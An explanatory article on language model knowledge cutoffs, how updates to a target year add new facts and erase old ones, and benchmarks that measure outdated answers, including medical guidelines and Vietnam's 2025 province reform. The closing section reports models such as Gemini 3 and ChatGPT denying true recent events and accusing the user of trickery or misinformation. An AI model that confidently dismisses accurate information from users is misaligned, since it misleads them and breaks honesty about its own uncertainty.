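# Bringing a language model's knowledge up to a target year, and what happens to its older knowledge

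## What does it mean for a language model to be out of date?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this, and learns many facts, from text that people wrote over many years. Its developers stop supplying text some time before they release it, so it misses later changes in the world. A model is out of date when it answers a question about the present with something that used to be true, or cannot answer because the matter arose after its training text ended. Developers can respond by training the model further, wording the prompt to indicate the right year, or supplying recent documents with the question. Further training changes the model itself, so it can also cause errors on questions the model used to answer correctly.

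### How a model comes by its facts

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather an enormous body of text, mostly web pages, and the model predicts each word from the words before it. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the word that came next gets a slightly higher probability. The model has no table of facts. Learning a fact only means coming to give a high probability to the words that state it. For example, if thousands of articles call Mauricio Pochettino the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur, a London football club, the model comes to give "Pochettino" a high probability after phrases like "Tottenham's head coach,".

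Developers usually pool several snapshots of the web and shuffle them before training a language model, according to *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026). A snapshot from 2020 or later includes pages from 2018 that were still online, so old and new statements about the same subject are mixed together, often with no date on either.

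A freshly pretrained model continues text, and it may continue a question with another question. Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains it to answer instead. Developers assemble example prompts with the responses they want, and training adjusts the same weights to make those responses more likely. SFT is part of post-training, the stage after pretraining. Anthropic describes this sequence for its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model. The examples mostly shape how a model answers, but developers can also put new facts in them.

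Continued pretraining trains a finished model on a new collection of documents, again by plain next-word prediction. For example, a developer could take a model whose training text ended in 2022 and train it on news from 2023. *Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) describes continued pretraining as one of the two usual ways to update a model after release. The other is knowledge editing, which changes selected weights directly so that the model gives a new answer for a particular fact.

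The model's weights do not change between these rounds of training. Conversations with users do not alter them, and neither do web searches. The model reads the pages a search returns and uses them for that reply, without storing them in its weights.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of pre-1918 Polish, summarizes two early studies of how outdated models perform. Lazaridou and colleagues showed in 2021 that models do worse on text from after their training period, and that making them larger does not by itself fix the problem. In 2022, Luu and colleagues found across eight tasks that continued pretraining recovers only part of the lost performance.

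### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no text. It always falls before the release date, because training and testing take time. *How stale is your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) lists both dates for twenty models that were current in mid-September 2026, with a link to the laboratory's own document for each. The dates in the table below come from that list, except those for Claude Fable 5, which come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. Where a laboratory gives only a month for the cutoff, the gap between cutoff and release is measured from the end of that month.

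| Model | Laboratory | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | January 2025 | 19 February 2026 | about 13 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | about 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | about 2 months |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 1 February 2026 | 12 August 2026 | about 6 months |
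| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | about 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | about 4 months |

The cutoff date has not changed much in newer releases. Anthropic lists June 2026 for all four of its current models, including Fable 5.2. Jozefiak found no published cutoff for ten of the twenty models on his list, including those from DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba.

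Facts can change within a few months. Thomas Frank was Tottenham's head coach in January 2026, and Igor Tudor replaced him in February. By 5 April the head coach was Roberto De Zerbi, whom the club's website interviewed a week before his first match (Tottenham Hotspur, *Roberto De Zerbi*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 came out in June, but its training data ended while Frank was still head coach. The gap between that data and the present grows for as long as people use the model. Anthropic promises not to retire Fable 5 before June 2027, when its newest training text will be about sixteen months old.

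A published cutoff also tends to overstate how current a model's knowledge is. Fabre and colleagues note that models are often more accurate about years well before the cutoff than about the period just before it. Anthropic therefore publishes two dates for each model, the training data cutoff and the date up to which it considers the model's knowledge reliable, although the two are the same for Fable 5.

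Outsiders can try to check a published cutoff by testing what the model knows. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions, with eight options each, about what happened on particular days. Errors rise gradually as the days get more recent, and Shankar took the midpoint of that rise as the estimated cutoff. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the estimate agreed with the published date. Claude Opus 5 has a published cutoff of May 2026, but it seemed to know nothing beyond what models with a January 2026 cutoff knew, and questions about software package versions gave the same result. Shankar presents these as estimates, and a quiz cannot establish what was in the training data. Still, it seems safer to treat a published cutoff as the latest date a model could know about than to assume its knowledge extends that far.

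### Facts with a start and an end

Who coaches a team is a time-sensitive fact, with a start date and an end date. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) writes such a fact as an answer with the interval in which it is valid, (*a*, *start*, *end*). A question *q* comes with a set of these, and A(*q*, *t*) is the set of answers whose interval contains the time *t*. A reply at time *t* is correct if it belongs to A(*q*, *t*). The same name can therefore be right one year and wrong the next, even if the training text was correct when it was written.

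The Tottenham post will serve as the example from here on. KairosQA, a set of questions that Fabre and colleagues built from the public database Wikidata, records its holders by year:

| Year | Head coach of Tottenham Hotspur in KairosQA |
|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | Mauricio Pochettino |
| 2020 | José Mourinho |
| 2021–2023 | Antonio Conte |

Yearly records don't show when in a year a change happened. Mourinho managed Tottenham from 20 November 2019 to April 2021, and Conte from November 2021 to March 2023. This lack of detail is harmless for most purposes, but it can determine whether an answer about 2019 or 2021 counts as correct.

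A dated question specifies a year, as in "Who was the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur in 2018?" An undated question, such as "Who is the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur?", is about the present. Zhao and Zhu accept any answer to a dated question that was true at some point in that year, so either Pochettino or Mourinho would be correct for 2019. For an undated question, they expect the latest answer.

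To mark a reply to an undated question, an evaluator must first decide when "now" is. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, fetched the correct answers from Wikidata in real time so that their answer key stayed current. An evaluator can instead choose a target year, the year for which the model's answers to undated questions should be correct, and mark every reply against the facts of that year. If the target year is 2022, the right answer is Conte, even if the test takes place in 2026.

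### Outdated, never correct, or no answer

Suppose the target year is 2022 and a model gets the undated question wrong. It may reply "José Mourinho" or "Mauricio Pochettino". Each answer is outdated because it is not in A(*q*, 2022) but is in A(*q*, *s*) for some earlier year *s*. The model may instead reply "Pep Guardiola", which was never correct because he has never coached Tottenham. Or it may reply that it does not know.

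A plain accuracy score counts these answers as equally wrong, though they point to different faults. "Guardiola" suggests that the model never learned the fact well or is guessing. "Pochettino" shows that the model learned something about this club and this post, but gave an answer from the wrong time. The label also depends on when someone asks, since "Conte" was correct in 2022 and is outdated in 2026.

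Outdated answers are hard to catch because they look like correct ones. A search quickly exposes an invented coach, but many old articles will confirm Pochettino. In more serious fields, this does damage. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a model that gave guidance on exposure regulations using higher, less protective thresholds, without indicating that its information might be old. It would have been more useful for the model to say it didn't know.

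Zhao and colleagues argue that a model that lacks the newest fact should give the most recent answer it has, rather than no answer. They also tried training a model to state which year its answer comes from. "Mourinho, as of 2020" is true. For someone asking in 2022, it is also a better answer than "Pochettino", because it is only one coach out of date in the KairosQA record.

### The newer fact may be missing, or present and unused

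An outdated answer can have two causes, and they call for different remedies.

The newer fact may be missing from the weights. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) formalizes this case. Each fact is a subject, a relation, an object and a timestamp, for instance (Tottenham Hotspur, head coach, Roberto De Zerbi, April 2026). The model's pretraining data covers the time up to T₀, and the facts it needs are dated between T₀ and a later time T₁. If T₀ is January 2026, rewording the question won't help the model recall De Zerbi's appointment, because nothing in the weights connects him with the post. Someone has to train the model on text that contains the fact or supply the fact with the question.

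A model may also have the newer fact in its weights and still give the old one. Llama 2, a model from Meta, has a cutoff of September 2022, yet Zhao and colleagues found that its answers to time-sensitive questions best matched the facts as of 2019. When asked who coaches Tottenham, with no date given, a model may assign some probability to "Conte", some to "Mourinho" and most to "Pochettino", whose five years in the job produced a lot of text. It then answers "Pochettino", although it has learned all three names. The remedy is elicitation, which means using a prompt or some finetuning to get the model to use the newer fact it already has.

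The obvious way to tell the causes apart is to put a date in the question. If a model answers "Pochettino" to the undated question and "Conte" when asked about 2022, it contains the newer fact. Zhao and colleagues used a more lenient test to choose their training questions. They put the target year in the prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and compared them with the correct one. A correct answer among the ten suggests that the model contains the fact, though it could also be a lucky guess. Ten wrong answers are weaker evidence that the fact is missing, since a differently worded prompt might have produced it.

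A model lacks facts from after its cutoff date, but it can also lack earlier ones, so the date alone doesn't determine which facts are missing. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model can fail to memorise a fact that was in its training text. For example, if only a handful of articles named a minor club's coach shortly before the cutoff, the model may well be unable to recall who the coach was. Such a fact needs adding just as much as one from the following year.

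A developer who assumes that a model knows a fact it never learned will try prompt after prompt for an answer the model does not have. Someone who wants only to elicit what the model knows may also finetune it on answers it never learned. Zhao and colleagues warn that this can encourage the model to make things up, because the training rewards replies with no basis in what it has read. For this reason, they chose questions that the model could already sometimes answer.

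### What a good update has to do

If developers update a model that answers as of 2020 to answer as of 2022, it should then reply "Conte" when asked who Tottenham's head coach is. The update is meant to produce such new answers, and most people would check for them.

The model should also still answer "Pochettino" when the question is about 2018. An update such as Conte's arrival differs from a correction because the older fact remains true of its own period. Zhao and Zhu illustrate what they call an overwrite with an invented person whose employer in 2020 changes from Google to PepsiCo. Training continues until "PepsiCo" has a higher probability than "Google", and "Google" is then the wrong answer for 2020. After a change of coach, however, the same weights must stop ranking "Mourinho" first when the question has no date but still rank it first when the question says 2020.

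Finally, the update should preserve facts that haven't changed. Tottenham was a London club in both 2020 and 2022. Guardiola coached Manchester City in both years, so an undated question about who coaches the club should get the same answer before and after the update. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, call a question evergreen if its answer stays stable over time and mutable if it changes. Unchanged facts can answer either kind of question. Manchester City could have replaced Guardiola between 2020 and 2022 but didn't, and a model updated on many new appointments might wrongly name a new coach there too.

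A model can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. If it answers "Conte" whatever the year in the question, it has learned the new fact but lost the history. Training only on recent text risks making the model forget older data more widely, according to *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), because an ordinary language model has no record of which facts are old and which are new.

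## How are new knowledge and lost old knowledge measured?

To test whether an update has worked, evaluators need questions that don't specify a year, with the correct answer for each of many years. Zhao and colleagues built such a set, TAQA (TemporalAlignmentQA), for their experiments on target-year finetuning. Evaluators can use TAQA to show that a model now gives newer answers, but they need other questions to find out what the model lost in the update.

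### The TAQA dataset

Zhao and colleagues extracted the tables from a January 2024 copy of English Wikipedia and used date columns to find the 17,932 that had information for every year from 2010 to 2023. They gave GPT-4 each table's page title, section names and a few sample rows, and asked it to write natural questions that did not mention a year and to name the column containing the answers. From a table of football managers who had won the Champions League, it produced "Who is the winning manager of the UEFA Champions League?" The answers include José Mourinho for 2010, Jürgen Klopp for 2019 and Pep Guardiola for 2023.

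GPT-4 worded the questions, but the answers came from the tables, so gaps in GPT-4's knowledge could not cause errors in the answer key. Zhao and colleagues started with 96,309 candidate questions and kept only those with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They also removed near-duplicates and 90% of the questions with numeric or very common answers, because a model could score well on those by repeating a frequent answer.

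This left 20,148 questions: 10,148 for training, 1,000 for development and 9,000 for testing. All the questions from any one Wikipedia page went into the same group, so a finetuned model is unlikely to have simply learned the test answers from its training questions. The team checked 200 questions by hand and judged 185 correct, so even a perfect model would lose some marks. Six of the faulty questions came from tables without real dates, and in five GPT-4 had added a condition that tied the question to a single time.

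The average question has 15.6 different answers, so TAQA's questions are skewed towards things that change almost every year, such as the winners of annual competitions, rather than things that change less often, such as a football club's head coach.

### Three scores from one reply

TAQA replies are short, and Zhao and colleagues mark them by the words they share with the correct answer. The measure is token-level F1, which Chen, Wang and Wang (2021), in *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions*, define by splitting both answers into words. Precision *P* is the share of the reply's words that occur in the correct answer. Recall *R* is the share of the correct answer's words that occur in the reply. Then

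F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If the correct answer is "Antonio Conte" and the model replies "Conte", precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 2/3. Exact match, a stricter measure, would give 0. The wrong answer "Antonio Banderas" would get an F1 of 1/2 for the shared first name, and "Tottenham's coach is Antonio Conte" would get only about 0.57 because of the extra words. A model can therefore raise its F1 just by learning to answer briefly. To limit this, Zhao and colleagues gave five sample questions with short answers to the models they had not finetuned.

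Three scores are based on F1. F*ⁱ* is the F1 of a reply against the correct answer for year *i*, and *j* is the target year.

- Target-year F1 is F*ʲ*, the match with the target year's answer.
- Historical-max F1 is the largest F*ⁱ* for any year from 2000 to 2023.
- Decayed F1 is the largest value of F*ⁱ* × 0.8^|*i* − *j*|, so a match loses a fifth of its value for each year between it and the target.

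Suppose the target year is 2022 and a reply exactly matches an answer that was true only in 2019. If it shares no words with the 2022 answer, its target-year F1 is 0. Its historical-max F1 is 1. Its decayed F1 is 0.8³ = 0.512, because 2019 is three years from 2022. With the KairosQA record of Tottenham's coaches as the answer key, the scores for 2022 are:

| Reply | Correct in | Target-year F1 | Historical-max F1 | Decayed F1 |
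|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonio Conte | 2021–2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| José Mourinho | 2020 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Mauricio Pochettino | 2014–2019 | 0 | 1 | 0.512 |
| Pep Guardiola | never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Published figures are averages over all the test questions, usually multiplied by 100.

Target-year F1 gives 0 to both an outdated answer and one that was never correct. Historical-max F1 distinguishes the two, but it shows only that an answer was once true, not that the model knows when it was true. For example, a model that picked a past Tottenham coach at random would score 1 every time.

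Decayed F1 gives partial credit for answers that are nearly up to date, but its average is hard to interpret. Two answers that are each three years old average 0.512, while one current answer and one invented answer average 0.5. The formula also scores answers that are too recent the same way as answers that are too old. If the target year is 2018, "Mourinho" scores 0.64 even though he had not yet taken the job.

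Zhao and colleagues took 6,619 test questions whose answers had recently changed and sorted the replies into correct, outdated and never correct. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls outdated answers "stale recall" and answers that were never correct "confabulation".

### What counts as forgetting

An evaluator can also score the replies to undated questions against the answers for each past year. After an update to 2022, the score for 2015 should fall, because the update is meant to replace old answers with current ones. If a model asked who coaches Tottenham used to answer "Pochettino" and now answers "Conte", its score against the 2015 answer drops from 1 to 0. This drop doesn't show that the model has lost the old fact, since it may still answer "Pochettino" when asked who coached Tottenham in 2015.

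Only questions whose correct answer is the same before and after the update can reveal forgetting. These include questions about unchanged facts and dated questions about the past, such as "Who was Tottenham's head coach in 2015?" The evaluator has to ask them both before and after the update, because a wrong answer afterwards shows forgetting only if the model knew the answer before.

Comparing the model's replies before and after the update question by question also helps, because its average stays the same if it loses ten correct answers and gains ten others. Even when the model stops answering a question correctly, the knowledge may still be in its weights.

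TAQA by itself contains neither kind of question, because its questions have no dates and the answer to each has changed at least four times since 2000. A fall in historical-max F1 is a warning sign, because it means more replies match no year's answer. But the model may still know the older answer and be guessing at a recent one it never learned.

Here, "forgetting" means only the loss of answers that the model gave correctly before further training. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* uses the word more broadly, to include a model's failure to memorise facts from years that are thinly covered in its training text.

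### Tests with dated questions and unchanged facts

TempLAMA, the test set introduced in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, has 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements made from Wikidata, each given with a year from 2010 to 2020. The correct completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. An evaluator can therefore check whether a model that has learned the newer club still gives the older one for 2012. No person or organisation is the subject of both a training and a test statement. The facts were chosen because they change, so the set is of little use for measuring damage to a model's knowledge of stable facts.

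*StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) puts the date of asking before each question, as in "Today is Wednesday, May 6, 2020." The answers come from news articles published between 2007 and 2020. About half of the questions are about articles from the month before the question date, and test whether the model has learned new material. The rest are about articles from any time since 2007, and test whether it has retained older material. Many of these older questions are about single events, such as who scored for a Scottish football club in November 2008. They are good for detecting forgetting in general, but less useful for detecting whether a model confuses successive holders of a post.

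Questions about a particular year test a model's memory only if it answers without reference material. Chen and colleagues ask such questions but give the model a Wikipedia article to read, so their scores mainly measure reading comprehension.

*SituatedQA* (2021), an early example of how to test unchanged facts, separates 267 questions whose answers had stayed the same since 2018 from 209 whose answers had changed. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022) automated a similar split in *TemporalWiki* by comparing monthly copies of Wikidata from August to December 2021 and labelling each fact as changed or unchanged. After filtering, each month had between about 1,400 and 2,000 changed facts and around 7,000 unchanged ones.

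Jang and colleagues score a model by its perplexity on the correct answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 10 corresponds to an even choice among ten tokens, and lower is better. The model has gained new knowledge if an update lowers its perplexity on the changed facts, and its old knowledge has weakened if the update raises its perplexity on the unchanged facts.

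However, "changed" also covers facts that editors had only just added, and Jang and colleagues note that an edit need not reflect a change in the world. The changed facts are scored only on their new answers, so the test doesn't measure whether a model still knows the old ones.

Such tests also become outdated. *When to Review* (2026) points out that the published TemporalWiki data are older than the cutoff of Llama 3.2, a later model from Meta, so even the "changed" facts are old knowledge for that model. Perplexities also can't be compared between models that divide text into different tokens. *TiC-LM* (2025) extends the approach to 61 months, with 10,000 changed and 10,000 unchanged passages for each month, but it too relies mainly on perplexity.

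In *CHROKNOWLEDGE*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) combine dated questions with unchanged facts. Their general-knowledge set has 8,330 facts that changed between 2010 and 2023 and 8,302 that could have changed but did not. Separate sets cover medicine, law, mathematics and common sense. They ask the model about each year five times, with different sample questions in the prompt, and count it as correct for that year only if all five replies are right.

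Asking about each year separately exposes errors that historical-max F1 would miss. One model correctly placed the footballer Nana Akwasi Asare at FC Utrecht in 2010 and 2012, but wrongly placed him at FC Groningen in 2011. However, the answer key can itself be wrong, because Park and colleagues fill gaps in the record with the last known answer. In their example, this extends Cristiano Ronaldo's Manchester United spell from 2009 to 2017, although he left for Real Madrid in 2009.

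Few tests both include unchanged facts and record when a wrong answer used to be correct. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, compared ten earlier question sets on changing knowledge and found only two that did both. A developer will usually have to combine several tests to see all the effects of an update.

### The same model can pass one test and fail another

A model that answers "Pochettino" when it has to produce a name may still choose "Conte" from a list. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) measured this effect of question format in *When Facts Change*. They wrote up to 922 questions about changing details of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and about disease outbreaks. They tested twelve models and, to be fair to each, left documents published after a model's cutoff out of that model's answer key.

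The models answered 12–51% of questions correctly in free text and 53–76% in multiple choice. When a model gave an outdated answer in free text, it picked the current one in multiple choice in 32–45% of cases, depending on the subject. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models often have the newer fact but fail to recall it.

That is plausible, but the gap between the two formats is weak evidence for it. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27% in free text and 63% in multiple choice on the Amazon questions, and 46% and 82% on comparable questions about facts that had not changed. The gap is 36 points in both cases, so multiple choice seems to be easier whether or not a fact has changed. Some correct multiple-choice answers will also be lucky guesses.

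Scores on multiple-choice tests also depend on the wrong options. When Nakshatri and colleagues looked only at questions whose wrong options included formerly correct answers, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini was about 15 points lower on two of the three subjects. A test with implausible wrong options could therefore make an outdated model look current.

Yes-or-no questions can overstate a model's knowledge if it tends to agree with false statements as well as true ones. Google's small Gemma 3 4B model agreed with about 81% of true statements about stable facts, but also with about 63% of false ones. Nakshatri and colleagues give credit only when a model accepts the true version of a statement and rejects the false one.

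Question format can even reverse a trend. Park and colleagues found that free-text scores on general knowledge fell for more recent years, while multiple-choice and true-or-false scores tended to rise. *Chronologic* (2026) took models' own low-scoring answers to historical questions and offered them as wrong options. All the reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were able to reject their own mistakes. Free text is the more relevant test for a model that people will ask open questions.

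Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can test its knowledge without having it generate an answer. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities of the old and new names for 8,746 changes of office-holder, averaging the log probabilities over tokens so that long names were not at a disadvantage. This method can reveal a newer fact that the model would not have produced in an answer. But it compares only two names, and the model might have answered with a third.

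The result also depends heavily on which cases the researchers count. In all four models Hossain and colleagues tested, the old name scored higher than the new one on 53–54% of the changes when the question had no date. They then dropped the changes where the new name remained too improbable even with a date in the prompt (below roughly 5% per token). Of the remaining changes, only 4–10% had the old name leading without a date and the new name leading with one. This smaller figure leaves out cases where the model may never have learned the newer fact, so it does not show that outdated preferences are rare. Someone asking for the current office-holder would still get wrong answers in those cases.

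Two sets of test questions can give opposite results even when the scoring method is the same. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two studies that had reached opposite conclusions about whether a passage of text sways a model more easily on changing facts or on stable ones. It applied one measure, the shift in the model's output probabilities, to both sets of questions. With Llama 2, the shift was slightly smaller for changing facts than for stable ones on the first set (6.6 against 6.9) and clearly larger on the second (7.1 against 6.0). The first set had identified changing facts partly by counting Wikipedia edits, so a film's director could count as a changing fact.

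## How often do models give answers that used to be correct?

Outdated answers seem to make up a small share of the errors on ordinary questions but a large share on questions whose answers have changed. Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advisers, asked 18 models 121 questions about money, five times each. According to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026), the 17 current models got 43% right on average. Outdated rules accounted for 2.3% of the failures, or a little over 1% of all answers. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of the failures, and incomplete answers for more than half. Saturn has a commercial interest in the result, and it marked strictly, failing any answer that left out a required figure, rule, warning or deadline.

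Researchers who study outdated answers mostly choose questions whose answers have changed. This makes the rates they report much higher, so those rates don't measure how often an ordinary user gets an outdated answer.

### Outdated medical advice

Medical societies reissue their guidelines every few years, which leaves a record of what they used to recommend. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, compared successive versions and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about the differences. One option matches the current guideline and one the outdated guideline. Two more are plausible but match neither, and the last is "I don't know". Four of the 14 models answered as follows:

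| Model | Current | Outdated | In neither guideline | "I don't know" | No valid choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 46.3% | 17.9% | 10.6% | 25.2% | 0% |

A model guessing among the three wrong treatments would pick the outdated one half as often as the other two combined, which match neither guideline. GPT-5 picked the outdated one five times as often as the other two combined, so most of its errors come from old guidelines rather than from guessing. GPT-4o gave outdated answers less often than GPT-5, but only because it declined to answer over a third of the questions. When Guan and colleagues asked what the older guideline had recommended, the models' accuracy was only 25–54% of their accuracy on the current one.

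*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on 512 questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had changed its conclusion. The models had to say whether the evidence supported a treatment, refuted it or was insufficient. Of their verdicts, 32–41% matched the outdated conclusion, compared with the third expected from choosing at random. Llama 3.3 agreed better with the newest conclusions than with the old ones, while GPT-4o did the opposite.

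Outdated answer keys also distort the rates, because they mark a model wrong for giving the current answer. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that 24–64% of the stored answers to time-sensitive questions in older test sets were out of date by July 2025.

Models can repeat outdated advice even when they are given text from the new guideline. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation together with text from the guideline that revised it. Qwen3 4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers. The rate was 10.7% when the guideline had changed the strength or certainty of an existing recommendation, and 3.0% when it had added a new one.

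Outdated content was a minor part of the problem, though. Only 58.5% of Qwen3 4B's answers fully reflected the revision, and many of the rest left out a condition or got the strength of the advice wrong. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 77.9%. Telling Qwen3 4B to put the revised evidence first cut its outdated content to 4.3% but did not significantly raise its share of complete answers.

### Vietnam's new provinces

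On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards with 3,321. Phan and Nguyen built ViAdminShift from this reform. The reform suits an audit unusually well because the changes all took effect on one day and official tables list what each old unit became, so nobody has to judge which answer is right. Nearly every question whose answer changed comes with the pre-reform answer, so a scorer can separate outdated replies from other errors. The 11 provinces and the few wards that the reform did not change serve as controls.

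The full set has 7,995 questions, 5,320 of them multiple-choice and the rest short-answer. They range from how many provinces the country has to how to rewrite an old address.

Phan and Nguyen first tested which models knew about the reform. They asked 67 models short-answer questions, such as which province Hòa Hiệp commune in Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, is in. (It is now in Ho Chi Minh City.) Each question came in three forms: plain, with "as of" and a post-reform month, and with "after the 2025 reorganization" in front. A model counted as knowing the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the wards when the question mentioned the reorganisation. Twenty models passed, but only one of them, Muse-Glimmer-30B, was among the 26 that Phan and Nguyen ran on their own or rented machines.

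These 20 models mostly answered the plain question with the old province. Fourteen of them gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the wards, and the old province alone in 14% to 100% of their answers. Muse-Glimmer gave the new province alone most often, at 55%, but its chat template includes the date. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so about half the time, and the seven other Claude models with knowledge of the reform did so at most 10% of the time.

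Mentioning the reform raised the share of correct answers by 48 to 100 percentage points in the 19 other models, and eight models reached 100%. A date alone brought six models to 100% but helped some others less. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, got 20% right with the date and 78% with the reform. These models had evidently learned the new map but did not use it by default.

Mentioning the reform has a larger effect than giving a date, partly because models can guess the answer once they know something has changed. MiniMax-M3 failed the knowledge test, yet it went from 0% to 43% correct when the question mentioned the reform. When the question gave only a date, MiniMax-M3 and two similar models stayed at 1–8%. Phan and Nguyen therefore treat the effect of the date as the better estimate of how much a model knows but does not use.

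The old-province figures count only replies that name only the old province. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in 2% of its answers but mentioned it in 86%, usually after the old one and with a note about the change. A reader would learn the current province from such a reply, but a program that reads only the first name would pick up the old one.

For some models, where the date appeared mattered as much as whether it appeared. Phan and Nguyen turned off reasoning and put today's date in the system prompt, the operator's instructions that come before a conversation. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. Putting the date in the question with "as of" reduced these answers more for almost every model they compared. With reasoning on, seven of eight models stopped giving them when the question included "as of".

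On the controls, which were wards in unchanged provinces, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 were 18 to 21 points less accurate when the question had either cue, because they placed those wards in a neighbouring province. This is the error described in the first section, in which a model biased towards change reports one that did not happen.

Phan and Nguyen also ran the full set on 12 models without reference material:

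| Models | Correct | Outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Seven small models that did not know the reform | 32–35% | 49–53% |
| Five models that knew it | 37–65% | 8–47% |

The small models were right on 73–91% of questions where neither the ward nor its province had changed. Where both had changed, they were right on 0–1%, and 88–95% of their answers were the pre-reform ones. Their errors on changed units therefore come almost entirely from outdated knowledge. Their accuracy on unchanged units is weaker evidence of what they know, because those questions contain the unit's name and a model can do well by repeating it.

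A question naming an abolished district could be read as a question about the old map, so Phan and Nguyen also asked for the province of wards under their post-reform names, choosing names that had existed before the reform too. DeepSeek's model still gave the old province for 82% of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first for 85–93%, so for those two models the figures for old addresses overstate the problem. The study covers one reform in one language. Most results come from single runs, and overall rates changed by up to 10 points when Phan and Nguyen repeated some of them.

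### Matching a past fact to its period

Putting a year in a question can only help if the model connects the fact with the right years. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested this with TimeStress, a set of 2,003 well-known past facts from Wikidata. The models do not have to produce an answer. They receive a question with its answer, such as "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama", and the researchers measure the probability of the answer. Then they change 2011 to a wrong year, such as 1998, and measure it again. The model wins the comparison if

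Pr(answer | right date) > Pr(answer | wrong date).

Each fact has on average 11 right dates and 74 wrong ones, given as years, months or exact days. The 18 models are the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of nine models from the Mistral, OpenELM, Gemma and Llama families.

The five best models won 72–83% of their comparisons, where chance would give 50%, so the models do encode some information about when a fact was true. However, the most reliable model won every comparison for only 6% of the facts, according to the preprint. Ammar Khodja and colleagues give 11% in the published version. This standard is strict, since one lost comparison disqualifies a fact.

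The kind of error is more worrying than the low score, because even on facts a model knew well, some of its errors were far from the start or end of the period. Ammar Khodja and colleagues looked at facts on which a model had won more than 95% of its comparisons. Of the wrong years that still beat a right one, 28% were at least the full length of the period away from its midpoint. For Obama's presidency, that means years before 2005 or after 2020. Models that knew the right years also did not always know the right months or days. In 38% of cases where a model had a perfect score at one level of detail, it did not have one at another.

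Tests of a model's history should therefore include years far from the right period.

### When a model denies the news

A model can also dispute a true statement because it concerns something that happened after the training data ended. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release, and it disputed that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Its pretraining data ended in 2024 and it had no internet access at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Gemini 3 replied that Karpathy was tricking it, and accepted the date only once it could search the web.

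The same error can be less visible. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes using Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. A summary of the model's reasoning described the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

On 3 January 2026 the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* recounts that the magazine *Wired* asked four chatbots about it that morning, using the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT replied that it had not happened and blamed the "confusion" on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied it. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* notes that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

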